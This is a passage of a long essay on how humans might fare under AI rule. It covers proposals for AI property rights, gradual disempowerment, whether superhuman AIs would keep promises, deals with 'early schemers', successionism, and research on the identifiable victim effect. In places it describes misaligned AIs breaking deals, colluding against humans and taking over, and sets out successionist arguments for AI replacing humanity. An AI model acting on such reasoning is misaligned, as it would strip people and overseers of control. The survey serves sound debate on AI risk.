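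In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people have spent millennia developing trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers who look, talk and act differently. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered him in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* She agrees that it doesn't matter much whether a trading partner has the same tastes. But the people Hanson was criticizing want AI that cares about humans getting what they want, and she thinks having such an AI would be far better than just trading with AI.

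Hanson's retirees are vulnerable because they need the locals to keep respecting their property even after the retirees have nothing left to offer. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to explain why AIs would do so. He notes that Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. According to figures he gave in an interview, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops after 1917. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation wasn't the only cause.

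Assadi therefore wants AIs with stable goals to have the right to earn wages and own property, because owners have something to lose from a revolution. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AIs to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from repeated small trades than from violence. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, whereas his is meant to work even if humans only live off their investments.

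Daniel Filan (2026), interviewing Assadi on the podcast AXRP, raised what I think is the most serious objection. Alaskans do useful work, and people in other states can easily imagine being in their position. But if humans produce nothing, the AIs could agree to cut out everyone who produces nothing, and an AI with a job would have no reason to feel threatened by that rule.

Assadi replied that useful AIs will eventually become obsolete too. An AI that expects a better model to overtake it will end up in the humans' position, with savings and no job, so it won't want a rule that allows others to rob the useless. Filan noted that this works only if AI progress continues and the old systems can't upgrade themselves. Assadi answered that humans might then be able to upgrade themselves too. That seems optimistic, because engineers can inspect and edit an artificial network far more easily than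 a brain.

*Against Coercion* (2026) also relies on AIs' fear of each other. It proposes giving an AI inalienable legal ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. AIs would stay loyal to the arrangement because it would protect them from other AIs as well as from humans. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds an argument from competition: AIs that do business with humans should outgrow any AI that leaves to build its own civilization in the desert, because humans currently own the factories, power contracts and computers. This is a good reason for AIs to start out under human law, but a weaker reason for them to stay once they own factories of their own.

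Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI is far ahead of everyone, because it would have no other agents to frighten, or if AIs coordinate perfectly, because they wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace. In January 2026, he put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%. Someone who expects faster progress than he does should find his argument less reassuring.

### Owners who stop being in charge

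Humans who own property might still have no control, and might not even stay comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society serves human wants today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because firms and states need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. Around 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and most consumers get their spending power from those wages. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their work.

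People might not be able to use the power they keep in one area to regain what they have lost in another. Voters could demand laws that protect human jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that even history's worst regimes needed people, and that this eventually limited them. They also describe how humans could lose out without anyone breaking the law. If AI systems can make more money from land and energy than humans can, they can outbid humans for both, and food and housing may become unaffordable even as the economy grows quickly. Hanson also writes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

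The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares human investors to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, often without any violence. Newcomers built the factories and railways that produced much of the new wealth, and it was hard for landowners to invest in firms that didn't exist yet. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do. An AI that runs a company could have an even greater advantage over its human owners, who might lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

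Millidge also argues mathematically that if the existing owners capture less than 100% of new value, their share of the economy shrinks geometrically. If 1% of their share passes to AIs in each round of growth, the owners have 0.99ⁿ of the economy after *n* rounds, and fall below half after 69. If they lose half their share each round, they fall below 1% after seven. The speed depends on how long a round lasts. Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, but might double every month once robots do nearly all the work. If each round is one doubling, 69 rounds take more than a thousand years at today's pace and less than six years at the faster pace.

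Humans could have a shrinking share of the economy without becoming poor, because one per cent of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is ten times the whole of the original. Millidge thinks almost all humans could live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero, and expects human political power on Earth to outlast human economic power. A guest on Robert Wiblin's podcast similarly compared humans to kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads.

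Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questions how income would pass from humans to AIs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earn wages, people can produce more AIs so quickly that wages may fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AIs own things, since people can tell AIs to make as much money as possible and keep the proceeds themselves. Millidge partly agrees, and sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AIs. But he worries that people will build them by mistake or out of malice, or by allowing a little more autonomy each year.

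AI ownership of property is therefore the source of both Assadi's protection and Millidge's danger. AIs that own property have a reason to defend property rights, but their savings would also dilute the human share. A society that bars AIs from owning anything avoids the dilution but gives up the protection. Assadi's bargain could be a good one if the aim is for humans to be safe and well fed, but it is much less attractive if they are meant to remain decision-makers.

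Davidson expects a different bad outcome, in which a small group of capital owners, executives and officials keeps control while everybody else loses it. He guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what they intend, the loss of power by *all* humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He can't see how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would gradually lose power while truthful AI advisers warned them about it. If he is right, the premise that humans stop deciding is false, but the several billion people outside the group would still count only as far as the humans in control cared about them.

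Legal scholars disagree about whether political rights could prevent this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that it would speed up human disempowerment. It answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AIs and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Taxes might do less damage than they do now, since an AI may not respond to them by working less.

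*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expresses less confidence that law would stay under human control. If AIs have rights, law shapes their behaviour and they also shape the law, which could gradually become incomprehensible to humans. Human voters could then keep the formal power to change laws they did not understand. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) considers whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy will still hold in the far future. One of them, that democracy lowers the risk of revolution, would be hard to make to AI rulers who had no reason to fear a revolution.

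### Whether AIs would keep their promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods, reject bargaining with it. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published on their book's website, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down, which offers to share the universe's resources if humans let it grow. They argue that humans should refuse because the AI is unlikely to value honesty for its own sake, since human honour is a quirk of evolution in small groups whose members dealt with each other repeatedly. They add that once the AI is powerful enough, nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

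Humans also can't check whether the offer is sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that the car works. If dealers can tell which buyers know nothing about engines, they will sell those buyers the broken cars, whatever promises they make.

Software can solve this problem in theory. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote a program called FairBot that reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Superintelligent AIs might do something similar with each other, but humans can't read an AI well enough to take part.

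This is a strong argument against trusting a promise from an AI that will soon control everything. It is weaker against Assadi's proposal, in which AIs leave humans alone because of what other AIs might otherwise do. That proposal fails if AIs can make trustworthy agreements among themselves that leave humans out, as FairBot suggests they might. Assadi doubts they can, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than short programs that can be checked line by line. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well AIs will understand each other, and progress in interpreting neural networks could make humans less safe in this one respect.

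Both sides also appeal to colonial history. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Europeans broke treaties once Native American tribes could no longer resist. Assadi replies that removing the Cherokees hurt Americans too, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and made later wars worse. He also notes that some royal houses in India kept their lands under British rule. The clearest case he knows of in which colonizers may have gained by taking everything is Tasmania, where settlers met a small society with very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks AIs would be more likely to treat humans this way if they formed a separate, very powerful society that suddenly encountered humans than if they had developed alongside humans in the same organizations. But even if removal was a mistake for the Americans, the Cherokees still lost their land.

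Other writers want to make deals earlier, while AIs are too weak to take over. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying such systems to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous ones built later. The philosopher Will MacAskill has made a similar case, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* An AI with the wrong goals might prefer a safe bargain to a risky rebellion. Here the AI faces the risk that *humans* will break their word, and may want better terms to make up for it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the AI might break the deal, and that it is uncertain whether a large and obvious range of terms will suit both sides.

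Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals, but they don't think a weak AI can bind the stronger one it becomes, just as few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. Early deals might therefore help humans stay in charge, but they offer much less protection once humans are no longer in charge.

### Whether the conclusion refutes the definition

Suppose that humans lose all say and that their AI successors are indifferent to them. The energy ministry cuts off the heating, ten million people freeze, and a data centre runs slightly faster. If value is benefit to whoever decides at the time, this is a small improvement. Most people would call it a catastrophe and say that any definition of value that makes it an improvement must be wrong. On this view, the argument's conclusion is a good reason to reject its first premise, and we learn nothing from the argument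 about the worth of humans under AI rule.

McCluskey's reply about slavery doesn't help here either. In the notes to his post on Bayesian Investor, he suspects that the timing of abolition had more to do with technology, such as railways that made escape easier, than with new moral arguments. Perhaps the people in the freezing city also need technology more than a theory of value, but their deaths are bad whether or not anyone can help them.

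The better reply uses the present-day reading. The people who find the frozen city horrifying are decision-makers now, and their horror is the kind of concern that gives its residents weight. They can also apply their present concern to a world where nobody shares it, just as someone can think torture would be wrong even in a society where everybody enjoyed it. Under the definition, the ministry's decision is then wrong even though the AI successors are indifferent.

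This reply avoids the definition's most shocking result, but it makes the ten million deaths bad only because people alive today happen to mind. A future person whom nobody today cares about still doesn't count. A utilitarian doesn't have this problem, because suffering from the cold counts no matter who feels it. The problem also doesn't arise for someone who judges a system by the quality of its decisions instead of by who makes them, as the case for a handover in Forethought's newsletter does. Anyone who keeps the decision-maker view has to hope that people today care about strangers they will never meet, and care enough to give something up for them.

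## Which humans, or which descendants, people are loyal to

People who care a great deal about strangers can still disagree about which strangers matter. A doctor might spend a tenth of her salary on malaria nets and not mind whether any humans exist in 2300. Her brother might give nothing to anyone abroad but find the thought of human extinction unbearable. Both care about people they will never meet, but they would want different things for humans living under AI rule.

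People can be loyal to at least four things: humans who are alive now, the human species including its future members, descendants in a broad sense that may include AI systems, and certain values, such as kindness or curiosity, whoever holds them. Most people probably feel some loyalty to all four and notice the differences only when the loyalties conflict.

Suppose Awa sells fish in Dakar today, Ibou is born there in 2150, when AI systems make every important decision, and an AI has Ibou's culture and memories. Of these three, somebody loyal only to humans alive now cares only about Awa. Somebody loyal to the species also cares about Ibou, and somebody with a wide idea of descent may treat both Ibou and the AI as family. Somebody loyal to kindness cares about whichever of the three are kind.

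These loyalties also lead people to judge the opening case differently, in which several billion humans live comfortably but decide nothing important. For someone loyal only to people alive now, the date is crucial. If AI systems take over in 2045, most of the humans living under them will be people who are alive today, but by 2150 almost none will be. Someone loyal to the species will be relieved that humans are still raising children, though they may hate the loss of control. Someone who counts AIs as descendants may see one generation handing over to the next. Someone loyal to values can't judge the case until they know what the AI successors do with their power.

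### People alive now, or the species

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, feels much more loyalty to the humans who exist now than to the human species and all its potential genetic descendants. He thinks something will take the present generation's place whatever happens. People alive today can die of old age and leave the world to new humans, or they can develop advanced AI, which might replace them but might also let them live much longer.

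He illustrates the difference with a trade-off. Suppose a policy lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point but delayed a cure for ageing by 100 years. Somebody loyal to the species could accept this, but it would be much worse for people alive today. It would save 80 million of them on average (one per cent of eight billion), while billions would die who might otherwise have lived. The policy makes sense only if people who would never be born if humanity went extinct count for a lot.

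The example assumes that AI would cure ageing. Barnett responds to people who find this too speculative by arguing that extinction is speculative in the same way, because both require extremely powerful AI. That is a fair point about ability, but an AI that could cure ageing would also have to be willing to do it for humans.

How much risk the living should accept also depends on how much being richer would benefit them. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, which Barnett cites, the growth that AI might bring could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction if every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If the benefits of extra income shrink faster than that, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount, and people should accept far smaller risks. Large risks look acceptable again if AI also lengthens lives, because the gain is then in years of life, which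 extinction would also take away.

Barnett doesn't see why anyone should side with future humans over future AIs. If morality means joining useful coalitions, as in McCluskey's version of dealism, future AIs look like better partners than future humans because they will probably be much more powerful. But Barnett himself regards morality mostly as an expression of what he personally wants for the world, and the survival of a species is not one of his high priorities. He considers it speciesist to prefer Ibou to an equally valuable AI merely because Ibou is human. Awa therefore has a claim on Barnett that Ibou and the AI lack, and Ibou has no stronger claim than the AI by default.

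One reader argued that even a strict utilitarian should want humans to stay in charge for now, because humans could let AIs spread through the universe later if that turned out to be best. Barnett replied that this preserves the right options only if human values are especially trustworthy. Keeping the option to let AIs spread later seems worthwhile if humans might use it, but Barnett expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

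### Descendants without DNA

Hanson's loyalty extends further, to AIs themselves. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs are literally our descendants and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. Natural selection makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for how they and their descendants behave. He thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least the last ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help to build.

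He compares hostility to AI with a ban on leaving Earth. People might want such a ban because space is so much bigger than Earth that the colonists would eventually dominate those who stayed, and might even attack them. Taking sides could make sense once there were two rival populations, but nobody has left yet, so the future colonists and the future people of Earth are equally descendants of the people on Earth now.

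Hanson allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. This may cover more people than he intends, because it includes anyone who expects AIs to flourish in the new territory while their own grandchildren are stuck in the old one, unless they already count the AIs as their descendants too.

In a later post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he writes, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing that helped cause it. Pebbles kicked down a slope are technically descendants, and so are a computer virus and a novel, though most such lineages soon end. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likeliest to spread widely.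 Hanson expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards. But an AI that killed or starved humans would fail the standard of not harming our other descendants, so his own criteria give us a reason to be picky about which AIs we build.

One of his readers objected that people want children because of instincts and traditions that have never taught them to want AIs, and that broadening a word's meaning doesn't broaden the feeling attached to it. Another thought people rarely care about descendants as such, but are attached to particular humans and to the traits humans share. Appealing to natural selection doesn't answer either objection, because couples who use contraception also defy natural selection, and few of them think they are making a mistake.

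McCluskey objects that Hanson and the people Hanson criticizes both talk as if an AI must be either entirely our descendant or not one at all. McCluskey cares how much of his genes, in a broad sense that includes culture, an AI carries. He points out that mothers are selective about who fathers their children, and that fathers often worry about whether a child is theirs. AI developers are on course to produce AIs with a mixture of the values that are easiest to build in and the values of the most influential developers. McCluskey doesn't think values that an AI has only because they were easy to build in make it a descendant. Copying developers' values is closer to normal reproduction, but the AI may take after somebody other than him. He still expects some AIs to be human enough to preserve part of what he values. He also tries to shift his feelings slightly toward Hanson's view, because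 he suspects that people exaggerate how fundamental their goals are.

He has also noticed that Hanson sounds more worried about alien values when discussing a world dominated by the Amish and Orthodox Jews, even though both groups are human.

If descent comes in degrees, the AI could be closer to Awa than Ibou is. Ibou, raised by machines in 2150, may know nothing of the songs, prayers and jokes of today's Dakar, while the AI might know them all. Hanson would probably welcome both as descendants. Many parents would still choose Ibou, which suggests that ancestry or a human body matters to them independently of culture.

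Others care about how the change happens. One critic of AI replacing humans would accept humans gradually changing into something else, as long as each generation comes from the last and endorses what follows. Apes turned into humans in roughly this way. On this view, it would have been different if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and taken over the planet.

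### Whether it is arbitrary to fear AIs more than future humans

Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as a hostile "other". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to kill people, overthrow governments and take property, and likelier to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
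2. In fact, AIs are not likelier to do or be any of these things.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. One can defend that step by arguing either that AIs will be more like us than people fear or that future humans will be less like us.

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans do now, and because law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson argues too little for this. An AI can fit into an office without having anything like human values, and laws that protect humans may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. Carlsmith also argues that fear of those who differ from us is not always prejudice, since it is reasonable to keep someone who likes murdering people away from your children.

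Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously. Hanson thinks human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and economic change and only a little through argument. He thinks that even without AI, they may drift so far in ten generations that we would find the resulting world worthless. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, anyone who wants the future to be good has a reason to influence future humans more, not a reason to worry less about AIs.

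People often answer that we are lucky the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith points out that almost any creature, even one that wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad that nobody prevented it from having its values. He therefore asks whether the Greeks would be glad of this too, if they understood our world and thought it over. If somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, Aristotle would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to stop later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasons had much to do with the change.

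Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and thinks the same unease should apply to AI. He distinguishes such control from brainwashing, which requires a mind that already exists. For example, diverting a rolling boulder so that it presses a button that creates Bill instead of Sally does nothing to Sally's mind. He adds that training an AI is less innocent than diverting the boulder, because training reshapes an existing system.

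One of Carlsmith's readers thought Hanson had a further point, that "the AIs" may not be a team. Clever people could in theory band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little sense of themselves as a group. If AIs are just as divided, some of them might be on Ibou's side. Fear of AIs as a class would then look more like prejudice, though having AI allies wouldn't help Ibou much if they lost.

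### Values, whoever holds them

A person loyal to values has to decide how precisely to describe them. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson put this problem to Grace. You may not mind losing a particular song if people still like hip hop, losing hip hop if they still like music, or even losing music if they still enjoy something difficult and expressive that takes skill. Hanson could find no principle for where to stop. Grace replied that you have reason to preserve whatever you in fact value.

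In another of these conversations, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was asked about human values from the distant past. According to Lantz, he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he doesn't share them. He thinks there is something consistent in how humans have adapted to their circumstances, and he doesn't expect the same of AIs. He is therefore loyal to a very broad kind of values, and his guess is that they are safest with humans.

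Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar guess for different reasons. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing that humans want. They would like humanity to build superintelligent AI one day and to share the universe with strange new civilizations. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to destroy that future. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. It would probably take all the resources within reach, leaving no room for anyone else, human or alien. They therefore think people who value a variety of minds should not give absolute power to an AI that doesn't share that value.

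Soares illustrates this with a story about an engineer who isn't worried because he values complexity and expects the AI's goals to be complex. The AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever speak the same words, but nothing in the universe is conscious enough to watch them. The engineer went too far up Hanson's ladder by describing what he valued so abstractly that something dreadful could satisfy the description.

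Barnett is also happy for alien minds to flourish, but he expects a better result. He thinks AIs will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, even if nobody manages to give them exactly the intended goals. He also doubts that consciousness is rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and he thinks an AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy getting them as much as a person enjoys a luxury watch. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suspects that such optimism comes from comparing AIs to our children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

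This disagreement is mostly about what kinds of AI people will build. If the AI with Ibou's memories is conscious and kind, Barnett, Yudkowsky and Soares should all be glad that it exists. But an AI might speak Wolof and have memories of the kitchen without being conscious.

### Whether consequentialists must accept replacement

Consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are, seem to have particular trouble defending humanity. The philosopher Frank Hong set out the problem in 2024. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten AIs, each with 100 times as much wellbeing. Replacing the human would multiply total wellbeing by 1,000 and raise the average. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't avoid the problem. If each individual adds the square root of their wellbeing to the overall good, a human with a wellbeing of 1 adds 1, while the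 ten AIs add 10 each, or 100 together. The same reasoning applies to every other human, so it supports replacing them all.

Hong's solution is to apply the square root to groups. Add up the wellbeing of all humans and the wellbeing of all AIs, take the square root of each total, and add the results. If humans get *x* per cent of all resources and AIs get *y* per cent, the overall good is proportional to

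√*x* + √(1000*y*)

Since *x* and *y* add up to 100, the formula's value is greatest when *y* = 1000*x*, which gives humans about 0.1% of everything. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half. Either way, the best future includes humans, because the first bit of wellbeing in a group that has none adds more than another bit in a group that already has plenty.

The result depends heavily on how one draws the groups. Humans lose out as before if each individual is a separate group, or if humans and AIs form a single group. Hong suggests drawing the line where belonging to a group helps to explain large differences in wellbeing, but leaves the full theory for later. The approach can also favour a tiny elite. If a vast population of people with barely tolerable lives has a large total wellbeing, then under this approach it may be better to create one more moderately happy aristocrat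 than to double the wellbeing of everyone in that population.

Hong starts from the conviction that sacrificing humanity would be wrong and looks for a consequentialist theory that fits it. The result shows that a consequentialist can consistently oppose replacement, but it gives people without that conviction little reason to adopt the theory. The theory also protects humans' wellbeing but not their power, so it gives no reason to object to the opening case as long as humans get their share. Under Hong's rule, Ibou belongs to the human group, and the AI with his memories belongs to the other group if it can be a thousand times happier than he is. If its life is only about as good as his, the rule gives little reason to put them in separate groups, and swapping one for the other may then change nothing.

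### Successionism and value to someone

Successionists would accept AI replacing humanity, and some of them would accept humans dying out. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. Faggella's argument is about preserving value, whoever has it, while the researcher's is closer to Hanson's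 idea of descent.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that successionism attracts people who work on AI because it offers them a story in which they are heroes and the future will be good. The nearer people are to building human-level AI, he argues, the more mental conflict they feel and the more they want such a story. This may explain why people believe in successionism, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

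Wanting AI to make decisions is different from wanting it to replace humanity. In November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that he did not believe in surrendering human free will and that democratic processes should govern AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that AI companies have no better plan than a handover, and that the only decent alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Someone who expected AIs to look after Awa and Ibou better than politicians do could support a handover entirely for their sake, but a successionist doesn't need to expect that.

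Samuel's main objection is that successionists call AI more valuable without saying who it is more valuable to. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". Samuel doesn't want to keep humans exactly as they are, since farming changed our jaws long before gene editing, but thinks change should serve people rather than some universal measure of value.

This is a good reply to Faggella. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans have no cosmic duty to step aside. People can want humanity to continue without proving that humans are the best possible beings, just as they can love their relatives without proving them better than the neighbours.

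But the claim that value is always value to someone supports whoever is there to do the valuing, not humans in particular. An AI successor is valuable to the successionists at the symposium, and after replacement, AIs may be valuable to themselves. If no humans are left by then and no AI cares about them, humans will be valuable to nobody. Another critic of successionism argued that humans may pursue their goals without justifying them, and a reader made a similar objection, that AIs could say the same while taking over the entire reachable universe.

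Samuel's claim helps humans most if today's wishes about the future count, as they do on the present-day reading of the decision-maker view. If Awa wants children in Dakar to be happy in 2150, a future without them is worse to her. A valuer doesn't need power, so Ibou can be valuable to himself and to his mother, and the AI with his memories can be valuable to itself if it values anything. None of this gives the systems that run Dakar a reason to care about Ibou or that AI.

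## Experiments on helping known and statistical people

Anyone who wants to help humans living under AI rule has to help people they can't name or picture. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this greatly affected how much people give. In an essay in *Problems in Public Expenditure Analysis* (1968), he imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts will get worse and slightly more people will die preventable deaths. He expected few readers to cry or reach for their chequebooks.

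Real cases seem to support Schelling. When the toddler Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. People also gave more than $48,000 to save a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii. But such stories are weak evidence, because people tend to forget the sick children whose appeals raised nothing. Schelling's two cases also differ in more than whether the victim is identified. The girl is young, she will certainly die soon without help, and gifts would pay for her care instead of a tax. Psychologists therefore ran experiments to test for the *identifiable victim effect*, the reported tendency to give more help to an identified person than to statistical ones.

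### Drawing the number first

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes a test in which donors learned nothing about the person they might help. Students at Carnegie Mellon sat in cubicles, facing away from each other, each with $10 in tokens. Half of them then drew a card that made them lose all their tokens. Each of the others could share their $10 with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. Some drew the loser's number just before they decided how much to give, and others just afterwards.

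Donors who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 from those who still had to draw. About 46% of those who had already drawn gave away at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others. Donors learned nothing from the number about the loser's age, sex or character, so they can't have been responding to any of those.

The second experiment took place at the airport, shopping centres and other public places in Pittsburgh. There, 234 people filled in an unrelated survey for $5 and then received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. When the charity had already chosen, people gave $2.93 on average and 31% gave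 nothing. When it hadn't, they gave $2.33 on average and 43% gave nothing. The difference in average gifts was only just statistically significant.

Small and Loewenstein suspected that people find it easier to imagine and feel for someone whose identity is already settled. But when they gave the letters to 42 other students, both versions produced about the same sympathy and sense of responsibility. These students had no money at stake, which may have weakened their reactions.

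### Rokia and the eleven million

The best-known experiments compared donations to one identified child with donations to victims described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Those who saw Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

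Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. After this lesson, Rokia received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson almost removed the difference, but only because people gave less to Rokia.

A later experiment with 159 people produced the same pattern without a lesson. On average, people gave $2.38 when shown Rokia alone, $1.14 when shown only the figures, and $1.43 when shown both. In another version, people either did arithmetic problems or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. The arithmetic reduced gifts to Rokia but did not change gifts to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for one child without creating any for millions. They also conjectured that thinking could make people *more* generous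 towards those who arouse little sympathy to begin with, such as foreigners. If that is right, it could matter more for humans under AI rule than the drop in gifts to Rokia.

Comparing Rokia to 11 million Ethiopians is a problem because a few dollars might change one girl's life but would barely affect a famine. The arithmetic experiment partly addresses this, since doing sums about moving objects shouldn't make a famine seem any bigger.

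### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, kept the size of the problem more nearly constant. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University what they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). They told some students that the drug would save one sick child, and others that the same sum would save eight.

Students who saw a single child's age, name and photograph offered 84 shekels on average, while those who knew nothing about the child offered 47. Personal details made no difference for the group of eight, with students offering 43 shekels when they had the details and 44 when they didn't. These were only promises, but Kogut and Ritov also tested 78 students with real money, and an identified child received 6.4 shekels, compared with 3.2 for an identified group.

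A companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005), reports the same result among 153 students. One identified child received 10.7 shekels, and eight identified children received 5.0. But the preference reversed when students had to choose between helping the single child and helping the group. Apparently, few of them believed on reflection that one child deserved more than eight.

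Names and faces helped only when people were shown a single child, so giving them to every member of a population may not make people care about the whole population.

### What was left after the replications

In 2016, two researchers pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of *r* = .05 between identifying victims and helping them. On this estimate, identification accounts for 0.25 per cent (.05 squared) of the variation in how much people help. The correlation was .10 when the identified victim was a single person and −.09 when it was a group.

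Even this may be too high. If journals publish experiments that find an effect and reject those that don't, the published average will exaggerate the effect. The 2016 researchers saw little sign of this, but Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed their data with methods that correct for it. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and their corrected average was *r* = .002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did. The largest experiments in the collection had already suggested little or no effect, and one, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of .004.

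The three also repeated the work on Rokia, registering their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper end of the estimate was 0.3%.

Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues had handed out real dollar bills. This is a reasonable complaint, since an imaginary gift costs nothing and people may not think hard about its size. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kogut and Ritov found their effect with both imaginary and real gifts.

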